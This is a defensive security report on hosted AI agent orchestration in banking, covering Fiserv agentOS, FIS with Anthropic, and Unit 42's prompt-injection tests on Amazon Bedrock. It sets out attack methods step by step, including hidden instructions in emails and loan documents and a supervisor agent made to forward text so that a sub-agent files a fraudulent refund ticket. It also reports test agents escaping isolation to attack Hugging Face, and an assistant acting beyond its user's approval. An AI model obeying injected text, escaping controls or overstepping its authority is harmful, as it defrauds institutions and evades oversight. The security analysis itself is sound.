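# Security Risks of Vendor-Hosted AI Agent Orchestration in Critical Infrastructure

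## What vendor-hosted agent orchestration is

In vendor-hosted agent orchestration, an outside company runs the software that directs AI agents for a bank, utility, hospital or public agency. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools. A tool is any function or outside service that the agent can call, such as a database query, a mailbox search or a payment interface. The orchestration layer is the software that divides a task among the agents, passes messages between them and connects them to their tools. The vendor is the company that hosts this layer, and the institution is the organisation that uses the agents and owes the service to the public. Vendors usually depend on their own suppliers, such as a model developer or a cloud provider, which are fourth parties to the institution.

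For security, the main difference between an agent and a chatbot is the agent's tools. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system built on a language model that keeps state over several turns, plans and executes sequences of actions, and changes its surroundings through tools or messages to other agents. A chatbot that misreads a document gives someone a wrong answer, but an agent with a payment tool may transfer money because of the same mistake before anyone has checked it.

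### A reconciliation request, step by step

At the end of each business day, a bank does reconciliation, which means comparing its ledger with the settlement files from card networks and other banks to find payments that appear on only one side. Suppose a clerk hands part of this work to a hosted product such as Fiserv's agentOS, which is for agents inside banks' core systems. The clerk asks it to find today's unmatched payments, explain each one, and post a correction where the difference is below $500.

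The request goes to a supervisor agent, which assigns parts of the task to two other agents, called sub-agents. A documents agent opens the settlement files and the emails in which other banks explain their payments, and writes a summary. A ledger agent takes the summary, queries the bank's ledger and posts the corrections. The supervisor agent then reports to the clerk. The bank is invented, but the structure is ordinary. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a design in which a supervisor agent directs several sub-agents in its guidance on multi-agent orchestration. The guidance also describes specialised agents that reach outside databases and interfaces through a common gateway.

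Almost every step needs a credential, usually an access token, which lets software use an account without a password. The table shows a typical division of the work, though a contract or product setting can change any entry.

| Step | Who runs the component | Credential in use | Who can see the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk sends the request | Bank (sign-in), vendor (the page that takes the request) | The clerk's own sign-in | Bank for the sign-in, vendor for the text of the request |
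| The supervisor agent plans and delegates | Vendor; the model often runs at a fourth party | The vendor's key for the model | Vendor; the bank sees what the vendor exports |
| The documents agent reads files and emails | Vendor | A token for the bank's file store and mailbox | Bank for the access, vendor for the reason behind it |
| The ledger agent queries the ledger and posts corrections | Vendor runs the agent; the bank or its core-system supplier runs the ledger | A token with permission to write to the ledger | Bank for the entries, vendor for the messages that led to them |
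| The supervisor agent reports back | Vendor | The clerk's session | Both |

The last column matters once something has gone wrong. The bank's own log would show a correction, when it was made and which account made it, but the reason for it is in messages between agents, which the vendor holds. Well-built products do keep such records. In AWS's design, one service captures conversation flows and tool use, and another keeps detailed execution traces. The contract determines whether the bank can read these records during an investigation and how long the vendor keeps them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from five countries, describes a payment approval spread over several agents in which fragmented logs hide the faulty step.

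A hosted platform commonly stores the tokens in a vault between requests. AWS describes a vault that holds encrypted access tokens, the longer-lived refresh tokens that renew them, and keys for other services. According to the AWS glossary, only the combination of agent and user that originally obtained a credential can use it. This restriction keeps the documents agent from using the ledger agent's token, but it does not prevent the ledger agent from acting on a false instruction with its own token.

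Another choice is whose identity the token carries. HKU SPACE's *Implement on-behalf-of token exchange for multi-tenant agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway*, a repost of an AWS tutorial, describes the problems with the two simplest options. If the agent calls the ledger under its own service identity, the ledger has to trust the agent unconditionally and the audit trail no longer leads to a person. If the agent forwards the clerk's token unchanged, every system along the way receives a credential that permits everything the clerk may do. In April 2026 AWS added an intermediate option to its agent platform. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026), the agent can exchange the user's token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent and targets one protected system. In the reconciliation example, the ledger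 would then record that the ledger agent posted an entry for this particular clerk. The record would be more accurate and a stolen token would give access to less, but the token still would not establish that the clerk wanted this correction.

The bank usually shares the platform with other customers, each of which has a separate space called a tenant. The vendor's software keeps the tenants' data, agents and tokens apart, but all tenants rely on the same code, administrators and updates. A fault in these shared parts can therefore produce correlated loss, which is loss at many institutions at once from the same cause.

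### Self-hosted agents and ordinary hosted software

A bank could run the same two sub-agents itself. It would then hold the tokens, write the network rules, keep the complete log and be able to stop an agent without contacting the vendor. It would also need staff to patch and monitor the system, and there is no reason to assume that a mid-sized bank would do this better than a specialised vendor. In most cases, the model would still come from an outside provider. Hosting changes who holds the credentials, who can see what happened and how many institutions share a fault, but a documents agent is equally vulnerable to hidden instructions in an email under either arrangement. The two arrangements can also overlap. AWS offers its identity service for agents that customers host themselves, so a self-hosted agent may still appear in a vendor's directory.

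Like hosted agents, ordinary hosted software such as a payroll or customer-records service has tenants, stored tokens and vendor administrators, all of which attackers have exploited for years. The difference is in how the program chooses its next action. A payroll service's developers fixed the possible paths in advance, so a sentence in an invoice's remarks field cannot make the program call another function unless there is a bug, which the vendor can repair. In an agent, the model picks the next call based on the text it is given, including the remarks field. The bank therefore has to judge the ledger agent's permissions by everything the token allows rather than by what the developers meant the agent to do.

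### Why a model cannot keep instructions and data apart

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives a good short account of the problem. A language model works on tokens, which are fragments of words and are unrelated to access tokens. Before each call, the orchestration layer joins the vendor's standing instructions, the clerk's request and the email from the other bank into one sequence. The model computes a likely next token, appends it and repeats. Nothing in this procedure separates commands from data.

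In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a careless program passes them to the database to execute. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with blanks in it and supplies the values separately, and the database engine never interprets those values as commands. No one has found an equivalent for language models. Developers can put markers around outside text, train the model to prioritise the developer's instructions, or run a detector over incoming documents, but these measures only make a successful attack less likely. David C is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

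He considers it very possible that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. Models do differ a good deal in their resistance. In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) measured the attack success rate, the share of test attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal, and found that resistance depended mostly on the model. A more resistant model makes each attempt less likely to succeed, but it does not provide the guarantee that a parameterised query gives against SQL injection, and an attacker who can send a thousand emails needs only one to work.

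David C therefore emphasizes fixed safeguards outside the model that limit what a deceived system can do. He cites a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. This rule is hard to apply strictly in the reconciliation example. The other bank has no right to write to the ledger, so an agent that has read that bank's email should have none either, yet the agent's purpose is to post corrections based on such emails. The bank using the agent can partly solve this by placing ordinary code between reading and posting to check the amount, the account and the limit against the original files, or by having a person approve each entry. Both options sacrifice some of the speed for which the bank bought the product. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks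 on agents, draws on classical security to reach a similar conclusion, that the model is an untrusted generator of code and something else has to validate its output before execution.

### The terms for the attacks

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the system. The attacker might be a dishonest clerk or an outsider using the clerk's stolen sign-in. In indirect injection, the text arrives in data that the model reads. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the screening model to approve the application. In the bank, an attacker could send a payment email with a line in white letters at the foot stating that head office has approved a certain correction. The sender doesn't need an account at the bank or the vendor.

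When a system has several agents, injected text can pass from one to another. In a second-order prompt injection, the text makes one agent get a more privileged agent to act. The documents agent cannot write to the ledger, but it does write a summary, and if the false approval survives in that summary, the ledger agent receives it in a message from within the system. Malla and Siby, writing about agents that browse the web, collected several reasons from earlier studies why this tends to work. Agents may trust a message from another agent more than the same words from an outside source. Each sub-agent sees only part of the task, so the ledger agent cannot compare the approval with what the clerk asked for. Each agent along the way also summarises the text again, so a qualification such as "according to the sender" is easily lost. These reasons are not a measurement of how often banks' agents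 fail.

The ledger agent would in this case be a confused deputy, a trusted program tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. The problem is older than language models, and developers can fix it in conventional software by checking who each request is made for. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it receives the request and the attacker's text in the same stream. The attacker also benefits afterwards, because the ledger records a valid entry from a valid account.

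In lateral movement, an attacker moves from the first compromised system to others connected to it. In a system of agents, the attacker can do this through injected text that passes from the documents agent to the ledger agent. The attacker can also use older methods that involve no model, such as copying a token, signing in to the bank's file store, and using a password found there in an old spreadsheet to reach other systems. Dehghantanha's survey lists over-broad tokens as the typical precondition for lateral movement through cloud services.

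### Where an attacker can get in

An attacker can reach a hosted agent system through user input, retrieved content, tool descriptions and outputs, messages between agents, shared memory, stored credentials, and the vendor's administration and updates.

User input is the most visible of these and perhaps the least worrying in a bank's back office, because an attacker first needs an account. It is more worrying where the public can write to the agent, as in a customer chat window. Dehghantanha rates this kind of attack as lasting a single session.

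Retrieved content is whatever the agent fetches to do its job, such as emails, settlement files, web pages, and passages from a document store. An attacker only needs to place text where the agent will look. A poisoned document can stay in a store, and the agent can retrieve it each time a request resembles it, with no further action by the attacker.

Tools bring in text through their descriptions and their output. An agent reads the descriptions to choose among tools, and whoever supplies a tool writes its description. Chu describes a malicious server for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, that looks like a legitimate provider and siphons off data through instructions hidden in its tool descriptions. A tool's output can also contain text written by outsiders. The bank's ledger is a trusted system, but the reference line of a transfer contains whatever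 the payer typed, and the payer can be anyone with an account at any bank. When the ledger agent queries the day's payments, it receives those reference lines too. A bank that screens its incoming email but treats its own ledger as clean would miss this outside text.

Messages between agents carry injected text further, and if the agents do not authenticate one another, an attacker inside the network may be able to forge messages. Shared memory, the notes that agents keep from one session to the next, spreads injected text more slowly. An agent might store the remark that differences with a certain counterparty are always rounding errors, and apply it weeks later to a request from another clerk. Chu describes such an attack, in which a document from a routine web search alters an agent's long-term memory and affects an unrelated session much later, with no detectable anomaly at either point.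 It is hard to tell how common this could become, and none of the benchmarks Chu surveyed tests attacks that build up across sessions. Chu sorted the survey's 116 papers alone, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the complete absence of such benchmarks probably does not depend on a few sorting decisions.

An attacker can misuse an agent's stored credentials without deceiving the model. The Australian guidance warns of keys and tokens that organisations leave unchanged for long periods, share among several agents or protect poorly. A thief can use such a token from elsewhere until it expires or someone revokes it, and the thief's requests look like the agent's to the receiving system.

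Of the entry points, the institution has the least control over the vendor's administration and updates. A support engineer's console may give access to many tenants. An update can change the agents' system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every request), replace a connector, or switch to a newer fourth-party model that responds differently to the same email. Dehghantanha counts insiders and developers among the possible attackers, since they can plant an instruction in the system prompt, and treats the supply chain as a route to persistent compromise. An institution can filter its own documents and restrict its own tokens, but its protection against a compromised update is mostly the contract, the vendor's assurances and the ability to disconnect.

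### What counts as critical infrastructure

Laws define critical infrastructure by the consequences of its failure. The 2001 American definition covers systems and assets so vital that their incapacity or destruction would debilitate national security, the economy, or public health and safety. A 2013 presidential directive named sixteen sectors under this definition, including energy, water, financial services and healthcare. The European Union's 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities covers eleven sectors, including energy, banking, health, drinking water and public administration.

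Under this approach, it does not matter whether a sector has turbines or pumps. If payments stop, shops cannot sell, employers cannot pay wages and a power company cannot buy fuel. If a hospital loses its records, treatment is delayed, and some of the harm cannot be undone. The sectors also depend on one another, so a hospital with sound software still fails if the electricity goes out.

The kind of damage an agent could cause differs between sectors. Power and water companies use operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or control physical processes, so a wrong command there may open a valve or trip a breaker. In a bank, the immediate damage is a false record or a wrong payment. The bank can often reverse a false record once it finds it, but many small false corrections in a ledger may take weeks to find. A payment sent abroad is harder to recover.

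### Agents that exceed their scope without an attacker

Some of the same damage can occur without an attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to press reports of an AI assistant that booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not approved and the assistant could not undo. A far larger incident occurred during OpenAI's internal testing in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in a cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and, without human direction, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that roughly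 1,200 agents were on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The two accounts differ somewhat on the cause. OpenAI emphasises the agents' attempts to look up solutions, while METR emphasises their attempts to learn how the automated scorer worked. METR adds that its investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The incident involved a service that many agents shared and credentials that people had left exposed, both of which would be familiar to any institution with hosted agents. However, it happened in a laboratory's test rather than an institution's deployment. OpenAI had deliberately switched off certain safeguards, and it reports no effect on its customers' data.

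## Fiserv agentOS: agents inside banks' core systems

On Fiserv's agentOS, the ledger in the reconciliation example would be part of the bank's core system, the software that records its deposits, loans and transactions. Many smaller American banks and credit unions rent this software, and Fiserv is the largest supplier. Its then chief executive, Mike Lyons, told investors on 14 May 2026 that Fiserv had 25% of the American market and 3,000 customers on sixteen core products (transcript in Fiserv's *Schedule 14A*, 2026). That day Fiserv launched agentOS, which lets these customers run AI agents directly on their core, payment and card systems.

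### What Fiserv launched

Fiserv agentOS, which the company calls an operating system, is in practice a vendor-hosted orchestration layer with a catalogue of agents. On its product page, Fiserv divides it into four layers. The agents are at the top, above a governance layer that holds permissions, policies, settings, audit logs and a switch to suspend or kill an agent. The third layer contains the language models and the software that routes each task to one of them. Fiserv's own core systems and data are at the bottom. Dhivya Suryadevara, then co-president, told investors that the governance layer would also mask data and allow for human approval.

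The agentOS marketplace opened with four agents from Fiserv. They enter new business loans into the bank's core system, produce daily operational reports, analyse deposits, and sort alerts about possible money laundering. In its launch release, Fiserv (2026) also counts nine unnamed outside partners whose agents handle work such as disputes, regulatory compliance and reconciliation.

Six institutions were helping to develop the platform, but only First Interstate Bank and Boulder Dam Credit Union were running agents on it. The other four were Salem Five, City National Bank, Bank OZK and SouthState. The two pilot institutions reported few results. Boulder Dam's chief executive said that a report which used to take ten minutes now takes seconds. First Interstate's chief executive mentioned less manual data entry and shorter cycle times but gave no figures, and neither executive gave an error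 rate.

OpenAI and Fiserv are jointly developing some of the Fiserv-branded agents. According to a separate release (Fiserv, 2026), the two companies are also exploring faster replacement of old banking software, AI models with specialised banking knowledge, and cybersecurity services for smaller institutions. AWS supplies the infrastructure. Fiserv accesses models from several developers through Amazon Bedrock and runs the agents on AgentCore, the AWS platform that can issue the narrower tokens naming both user and agent. Fiserv promises "identity-bound execution" in the launch release but does not say there whether it uses those tokens.

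### What has appeared since August 2026

Fiserv expected agentOS to be widely available by August 2026. On 8 July, *Fiserv President Dhivya Suryadevara resigns* (Adams, 2026) reported that the executive who had presented agentOS was leaving. A month later, *Another tough quarter for Fiserv may lead to product changes* (Lucy, 2026) reported a review of the company's offerings after earnings per share fell 21% and core banking revenue dropped.

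agentOS was still on offer in November. By then an institution could buy credits and spend them on agents with different kinds of prices: a charge per question, a charge per finished job, or a flat subscription. It could test an agent with its own data in a separate environment called CERT and then move it into production itself. Of the four agents from May, only the one for commercial loans appears under the same name among the priced examples. Newer names include Regulatory Monitoring & Controls and Credit Default Early Warning.

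At the launch in May, Suryadevara described agentOS as a place where banks could build their own agents, but in November Fiserv still marked this function "coming soon", along with the connection to data from outside Fiserv. The product page gives no number of users, so it is hard to tell how far agentOS has spread beyond the six institutions from May.

### The companies behind the bank's agent

A bank that switches on an agent in agentOS depends on Fiserv and, through Fiserv, on several fourth parties. Fiserv's launch documents do not include contract terms, so the entries below on contracts and inspection are inferences from how Fiserv sells and describes the product. A large bank may negotiate more than these entries describe.

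| Company | Its part | Contract with the bank | What the bank can probably inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiserv | Runs the governance layer and often the core as well | Yes | The logs and settings that Fiserv shows it, and an agent's behaviour in CERT |
| Marketplace developer | Supplies an agent | Unclear, since the bank pays with Fiserv credits | The agent's behaviour in tests, but not its code or how the developer makes updates |
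| AWS | Runs the agents and provides access to models | None needed for agentOS | AWS's general documentation, but not the logs of Fiserv's account |
| Model developer, such as OpenAI | Supplies a model, and in OpenAI's case helps build agents | None needed for agentOS | Public documentation and test results |
| Cognition | Supplies an AI programmer that works on Fiserv's core software | None needed | The finished software |

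PYMNTS's *Fiserv Turns to Cognition to Modernize Banking Tech* (2026) reports that Fiserv plans to use Devin, Cognition's AI programmer, to modernise its core platforms. Cognition does not run agentOS, but its work affects the system underneath, so a bank that declines every agent in the marketplace could still run a core that an agent helped rewrite.

The bank stays answerable to its supervisors for the service, although it has a clear contract with only one of these companies. It can best examine an agent directly by testing it in CERT, but model routing makes that test less informative. Fiserv advertises that agentOS sends each task to the model that does it best at lower cost. Unless the bank can fix the choice of model, an agent that ignored an instruction hidden in a document during the test may later handle the same document with another model that follows the instruction. Fiserv also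 lists caching, the reuse of earlier results, among the platform's functions, but does not explain on the product page whether each bank's cache is separate from other tenants' caches.

### Analysis of one use: entering a commercial loan

After First Interstate approves a business loan, someone has to enter the borrower, amount, interest rate, payment dates and collateral into the bank's core system. Suryadevara described this as manual work with several hand-offs between systems. The agent collects the data from those systems, validates it and, in the words of First Interstate's chief executive, automates onboarding "directly to our Fiserv core". It therefore needs permission to read the loan file and create a loan record. Fiserv's launch documents do not list the fields that the agent may write.

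The attacks in this analysis are hypothetical. Fiserv mentions no breach of agentOS on its product page, but a company would be unlikely to disclose one there.

The easiest way to attack the agent is through the borrower's documents. Suppose someone has taken over the mailbox of a borrower's accountant and sends the bank a financial statement with a hidden line of white text that gives the approved rate as 5%, when it is actually 7%. On a $2 million loan, the false rate would cost the bank about $40,000 in the first year. If the agent is also allowed to enter the account that receives the money, the attacker could try to redirect the whole $2 million. Ordinary code that compares the new record with the terms in the bank's credit-approval system would stop both attempts. Using the model that read the statement to check the record would be much weaker, because the hidden line could mislead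 it again. A loan officer might also notice the wrong rate, since a small bank makes few loans of this size.

Because the bank moves agents into production itself, an attacker with a bank administrator's sign-in could deploy an agent with an altered configuration, or remove the step in which a person approves each loan. The attacker would not have to deceive a model, and the damage would be limited to that bank.

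An attacker could reach more banks by compromising a developer in the marketplace. Fiserv built the loan agent itself, but a bank might also use a partner's agent to summarise documents, and the loan agent might rely on the summary. An attacker who tampered with an update to the partner's agent could reach every bank that had switched it on, with whatever permissions each bank had granted. Fiserv describes its partners as vetted, but the relevant check for this attack is the one on each update after a partner has joined, and the product page gives no details of it.

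Tampering with a model could affect even more banks, but the attacker would have less control over the result. The model has no token of its own and can act only through the tools that the governance layer permits, and the attacker would have to predict which requests agentOS sends to it. Reading those requests would be more useful to the attacker, because they may contain loan files. Access to them depends on where the model runs and how long its operator keeps the text.

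If AWS had an outage, the bank could enter loans by hand for a while. A theft of stored tokens would be far worse, because the tokens could give the thief access to several banks' systems without going through an agent. Bedrock does not prevent prompt injection. Researchers have passed an injected instruction from a supervisor agent to a sub-agent there.

Fiserv's governance layer would be the most valuable target because it combines the permissions, policies, kill switch and logs. Someone with a Fiserv administrator's rights might let the loan agent write to more fields at many banks, have it post false records under its usual identity, and then tamper with the logs. How much of this is possible depends on how Fiserv divides its administrators' rights and whether it stores the logs where they cannot alter them. A bank can partly protect itself by exporting the logs daily to storage that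 Fiserv cannot alter.

These risks seem less serious for Boulder Dam's reporting agent, which needs to read account data but not change it. An attacker could use the agent to steal information or falsify a report, but could not change a balance unless the credit union had given the agent a token with write access for convenience.

### The case for one host

Fiserv's *From Assistance to Action*, an article for clients, presents much of the case for central hosting. The company expects institutions to have hundreds or even thousands of agents soon. If these came from twenty suppliers, each with its own sign-in, permissions and log, a small credit union would struggle to work out what all of them were allowed to do on a given day. On one platform, the same rules apply to every agent, an employee who sees something odd can suspend an agent without first finding out who made it, and an investigator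 has only one audit trail to read. Vishal Dalal, a product executive at Fiserv, argues that an institution must be able to reproduce every interaction if a regulator asks. A complete log can show what happened, but running the same request through a model again may give a different answer.

Expertise is another reason to use a vendor's agents. The Paypers' *Fiserv, OpenAI team up to embed AI in banking platforms* (2026) points out that community banks and credit unions often lack the staff to develop and deploy their own AI, and that AI inside a platform they already use is easier to adopt. They often lack security staff too, whereas a supplier with thousands of clients can afford specialists in prompt injection, and a single fix protects every client.

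A bank whose core runs at Fiserv has a more specific reason to choose agentOS, because Fiserv already holds its ledger. Buying agents from an unrelated company would give one more party a token for the core, while a Fiserv agent adds less to the existing exposure. This reasoning is weaker for marketplace agents that Fiserv did not build, since the bank is again giving outside developers access.

### The case against it

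A shared platform spreads faults as well as fixes, so an error in agentOS's governance layer could reach every institution using it in the same hour. Insurers find this sort of correlated loss hard to price. Fiserv has 3,000 core customers, which indicates how large this group could become, not how many institutions use agentOS. With twenty separate suppliers, each bank would probably have more small incidents, but the banks would be less likely to have them at the same time.

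A large supplier's expertise may also not always reach its clients. Lyons told investors about an American Bankers Association survey of core suppliers, reflecting 2024, in which the same software, Fiserv's DNA, came first when supplied by a reseller and last when supplied by Fiserv. He concluded that Fiserv had a problem with service, not technology, and the company has since enlarged its client teams by 16%. Service is a large part of security when a bank's agent misbehaves on a Friday evening, because the bank needs someone at Fiserv to answer, read the logs and say whether other clients have the same problem.

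Leaving Fiserv is also difficult. Suryadevara spoke of the "large, expensive core conversion" that modernisation used to require. Core clients have ten other Fiserv products on average, and Lyons described the company's contracts as long-dated. Fiserv told investors that it expects agentOS to strengthen client retention. This lock-in appeals to investors, but it weakens a bank's bargaining position, because threatening to leave is one of its few ways to get better security terms.

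Some clients do leave, however. Lyons said that revenue lost through departing core clients had risen over the last few years from 0.75% to 1.5% of revenue in the division that serves financial institutions. That is roughly $145 million, or 6% of its banking revenue, based on the figures Fiserv gave that day. One cause was Fiserv's plan to reduce its sixteen cores to five. Fiserv has since promised not to force any client to switch cores. Asianet Newsable's *FISV Stock Surges After Earnings Beat* (2026) reports that net attrition in core banking improved by more than 25% in the year to November.

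A bank can stop using agentOS without leaving its core system, which weakens the objection about exit. First Interstate could suspend the loan agent and have its staff enter loans again, if it still had staff who knew how. For a small bank already on a Fiserv core, Fiserv's agents are therefore probably safer than a collection of agents from elsewhere, as long as the bank keeps a working manual procedure. This advantage shrinks as more agents get write access and as the people who used to do the work retire. Suryadevara named retirements and difficult hiring among the reasons banks want agents, so the manual procedure may be the first thing banks lose.

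### FIS and Anthropic

Ten days before the agentOS launch, FIS (2026), a large competing supplier of core systems, announced a similar arrangement with Anthropic to build an agent for investigating possible money laundering. Anthropic's Claude models do the reasoning, and its engineers work inside FIS to help design the agent. BMO and Amalgamated Bank were the first banks involved, and FIS planned wider availability for the second half of 2026. FIS promised to shorten investigations to minutes, but its announcement gives the starting point as hours in one passage and days in another, so the figure seems more like a goal than a measurement.

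FIS divides the roles in much the same way as Fiserv. The core supplier stands between the bank and the model developer, and it keeps the controls and the audit records. FIS goes further by letting its agent connect to a core that FIS does not run. Even then the governance and audit layer stays with FIS, so a bank could have its ledger at one supplier and its agent's log at another. FIS also promises that client data will remain within infrastructure it controls, but it does not say in the announcement where Claude itself runs. In other respects FIS is more cautious. It plans its own set of agents instead of an open marketplace, it relies on one model developer, and its first agent gathers evidence and leaves every decision to a human investigator. Two of the largest core suppliers chose the same structure within ten days, so agentOS is not an isolated experiment, although two companies are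 too few to show what the whole industry will do.

The human investigator is a real but incomplete safeguard. The FIS agent assembles the evidence and brings the highest-risk cases forward, and some of that evidence may be text written by the suspects, such as the reference lines of their transfers. A money launderer could hide an instruction there to make the agent rank the case low, so that the investigator works on other cases instead. This attack would not require the agent to move any money. Fiserv's agent for sorting money-laundering alerts could face the same attack.

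## Amazon Bedrock: an injected instruction passes from supervisor to sub-agent

Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that gives Fiserv access to language models, has had two products for running agents. The older one, Bedrock Agents, launched in November 2023. Its customers mostly fill in a configuration: a model, instructions, tools and documents. The newer one, AgentCore, can also run agents that customers have programmed themselves. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*, the older product is now called Agents Classic and has been closed to new customers since 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, and no end date is planned, but it will get no new features or models.

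Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used text to mislead the models in Bedrock Agents and exploited overly broad permissions in AgentCore.

### How a request reaches a sub-agent

In March 2025, AWS made multi-agent collaboration generally available in Bedrock Agents and added monitoring of the agents' interactions (*Amazon Bedrock now supports multi-agent collaboration*, 2025). A developer creates each sub-agent separately, then links it to a supervisor agent with a name and a short description of its tasks. The supervisor uses these descriptions to choose among the sub-agents. AWS's *Use multi-agent collaboration with Amazon Bedrock Agents* gives the example of a mortgage assistant with one sub-agent for existing mortgages, another for new applications and a third for general questions.

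The developer also chooses between two modes. In supervisor mode, every request goes to the supervisor agent. According to AWS's *Introducing multi-agent collaboration capability for Amazon Bedrock (preview)*, the supervisor agent breaks the request down or paraphrases it, calls sub-agents one after another or in parallel, and then uses their answers to decide whether more work is needed. It reaches the sub-agents through a messaging tool. Paraphrasing makes an attack slightly harder, because it may drop or change an injected instruction.

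In supervisor mode with routing, a lightweight router first checks each request. It sends simple requests, such as a question about an existing mortgage, directly to the matching sub-agent, and the answer returns to the user without going through the supervisor agent. Complex or ambiguous requests still go to the supervisor agent. Routing makes simple answers faster, but the supervisor agent does not examine those requests before the sub-agent receives them.

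Two other settings affect which agents a user's text can reach. The developer can let the supervisor agent pass the whole conversation to the sub-agents, including anything an attacker typed earlier. AWS recommends this for continuity, but not for simple, specialised sub-agents. Sub-agents can also supervise agents of their own, up to an adjustable limit of three layers.

### Unit 42's test

Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* tested an energy-management application that AWS publishes as a teaching example. It has a supervisor agent and three sub-agents, which forecast energy consumption, advise on solar panels and reduce peak loads. The researchers ran it in their own AWS accounts, so no utility or customer was involved.

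The researchers assumed that the attacker was a legitimate user who could type into the application's chatbot, which makes the attack a direct injection. All the agents used Amazon's Nova Premier model and AWS's default prompt templates, the standing text that Bedrock puts around each request. The researchers did not enable Bedrock's two protections against prompt injection, the guardrail and the pre-processing step. The default templates helped them considerably, because they could study the wording in advance. A company that had rewritten its templates would probably have been harder to attack, though not immune.

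The researchers first found out which mode the application used by sending a request that the router and the supervisor agent would answer differently. The router's template contains a labelled list of sub-agents, while the supervisor agent's template mentions the messaging tool.

The researchers then had to find the sub-agents. The supervisor agent's template lists them but forbids the model to reveal their names or tools, so the researchers asked only for a general description of the help available. They made the question too broad for any one sub-agent so that a router would pass it to the supervisor agent. The reply described each sub-agent's work well enough for the researchers to direct a later request to it.

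To deliver an instruction in supervisor mode, they identified the target by its task and told the supervisor agent to forward their text unchanged through the messaging tool, which kept the supervisor from paraphrasing it. In routing mode, they only had to make the request seem relevant to the target's subject, and the router forwarded it.

The researchers used these routes for three attacks. They got the solar agent to describe its instructions, though only in paraphrase. Through the router, they got the peak-load agent to describe the purpose, inputs and outputs of its tools. In the most serious attack, the solar agent used its ticket tool, which is meant for solar panel problems that the system cannot resolve automatically, to create a fraudulent support ticket with a refund and free credits for the attacker. The agent's log showed that it had called the tool with the attacker's text.

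The ticket attack is a mild second-order prompt injection, since the supervisor agent got another agent to use a tool on the attacker's behalf. Unit 42 writes that the ticket issues the refund, but the log shows only that the agent created the ticket. At a real company, the attacker could get the money if another program automatically pays refunds on any ticket from the company's own agent. If a clerk first checks each ticket against the customer's account, the attacker has gained little over someone who phones in with a false complaint.

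Unit 42 tested one sample application on one model and gives no success rate. Its tests show that an instruction can pass from the user through the supervisor agent to a sub-agent's tool, but measuring how often this works would take controlled experiments. The tests also don't cover the main danger in the reconciliation example, an outsider who sends an email and never signs in. In a separate demonstration, Unit 42 used indirect injection to corrupt a Bedrock agent's memory, so an attacker can also affect Bedrock Agents through outside content. Unit 42 did not test whether an instruction injected this way can pass from one agent to another.

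### The protections and who has to switch them on

The researchers found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. Their attacks relied on how they had configured the application, and they confirmed that Bedrock's own protections block these attacks when properly set up. Palo Alto Networks advertises its products for detecting prompt injection in the same article, so it has an interest in making the danger look large. Its finding that Amazon's own features can stop the attacks is more believable because it goes against that interest.

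A guardrail is a filter that Bedrock applies to an agent's inputs and outputs, separately from the prompt templates. The customer has to attach it when creating or updating the agent. The guardrail must also include the prompt-attack filter, which customers can set to block attacks or only detect them. The guardrail could therefore detect the attack and still let it through. When AWS introduced multi-agent collaboration, it mentioned guardrails as an option in its demonstration but built both sub-agents without one.

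The pre-processing step uses a model to judge whether a user's input is safe before the agent acts on it. AWS's *PromptConfiguration*, a reference page for programmers, lists the step as off by default, but *Configure advanced prompts*, in the user guide for Amazon's separate European cloud, lists it as on. What seems to be an older copy of the reference page also lists it as on, so the default may have changed or may differ by region. Customers should check the setting in their own agents.

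| Protection | Default in Bedrock Agents | What the customer has to do | Effect in Unit 42's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail with the prompt-attack filter | Not attached | Create it, choose blocking, set a threshold and attach it | Stopped all the attacks |
| Pre-processing step | AWS's documents conflict | Check that it is on, and adapt it if necessary | Blocks the attacks when properly configured |
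| Narrow permissions and checks inside tools | Depends on the developer | Design and maintain them | Recommended but not tested |

Under AWS's shared-responsibility terms, AWS secures the data centres, the network and the Bedrock service, while customers secure the applications they build. AWS's *Prompt injection security* explicitly makes customers responsible for preventing prompt injection. It compares the problem to SQL injection, where AWS provides a secure database engine and the customer writes queries that an attacker cannot subvert.

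The comparison is a reasonable way to divide the work, because only the customer knows which refunds are legitimate. But it makes the customer's task sound easier than it is, because language models have no equivalent of parameterised queries. In its guidance on input validation, AWS claims only that prompts and guardrails reduce the likelihood of a successful attack.

*Securing Amazon Bedrock Agents*, an AWS article reposted by HKU SPACE, names four points to secure against indirect injection: user input, tool input, tool output and the final answer. Unit 42's chatbot attacks entered through user input. An instruction in another bank's email would enter through tool output, so the guardrail's success in this test doesn't show whether it would stop such an instruction.

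Unit 42 also recommends giving agents as few permissions as possible and checking their tools' inputs. Removing permissions would not have prevented the false ticket, because the solar agent needs its ticket tool. Checking the ticket's format might not have caught it either, since the refund request was in the free-text description. A more useful safeguard would be ordinary code that confirms the customer's identity and does not treat a description as approval for a payment.

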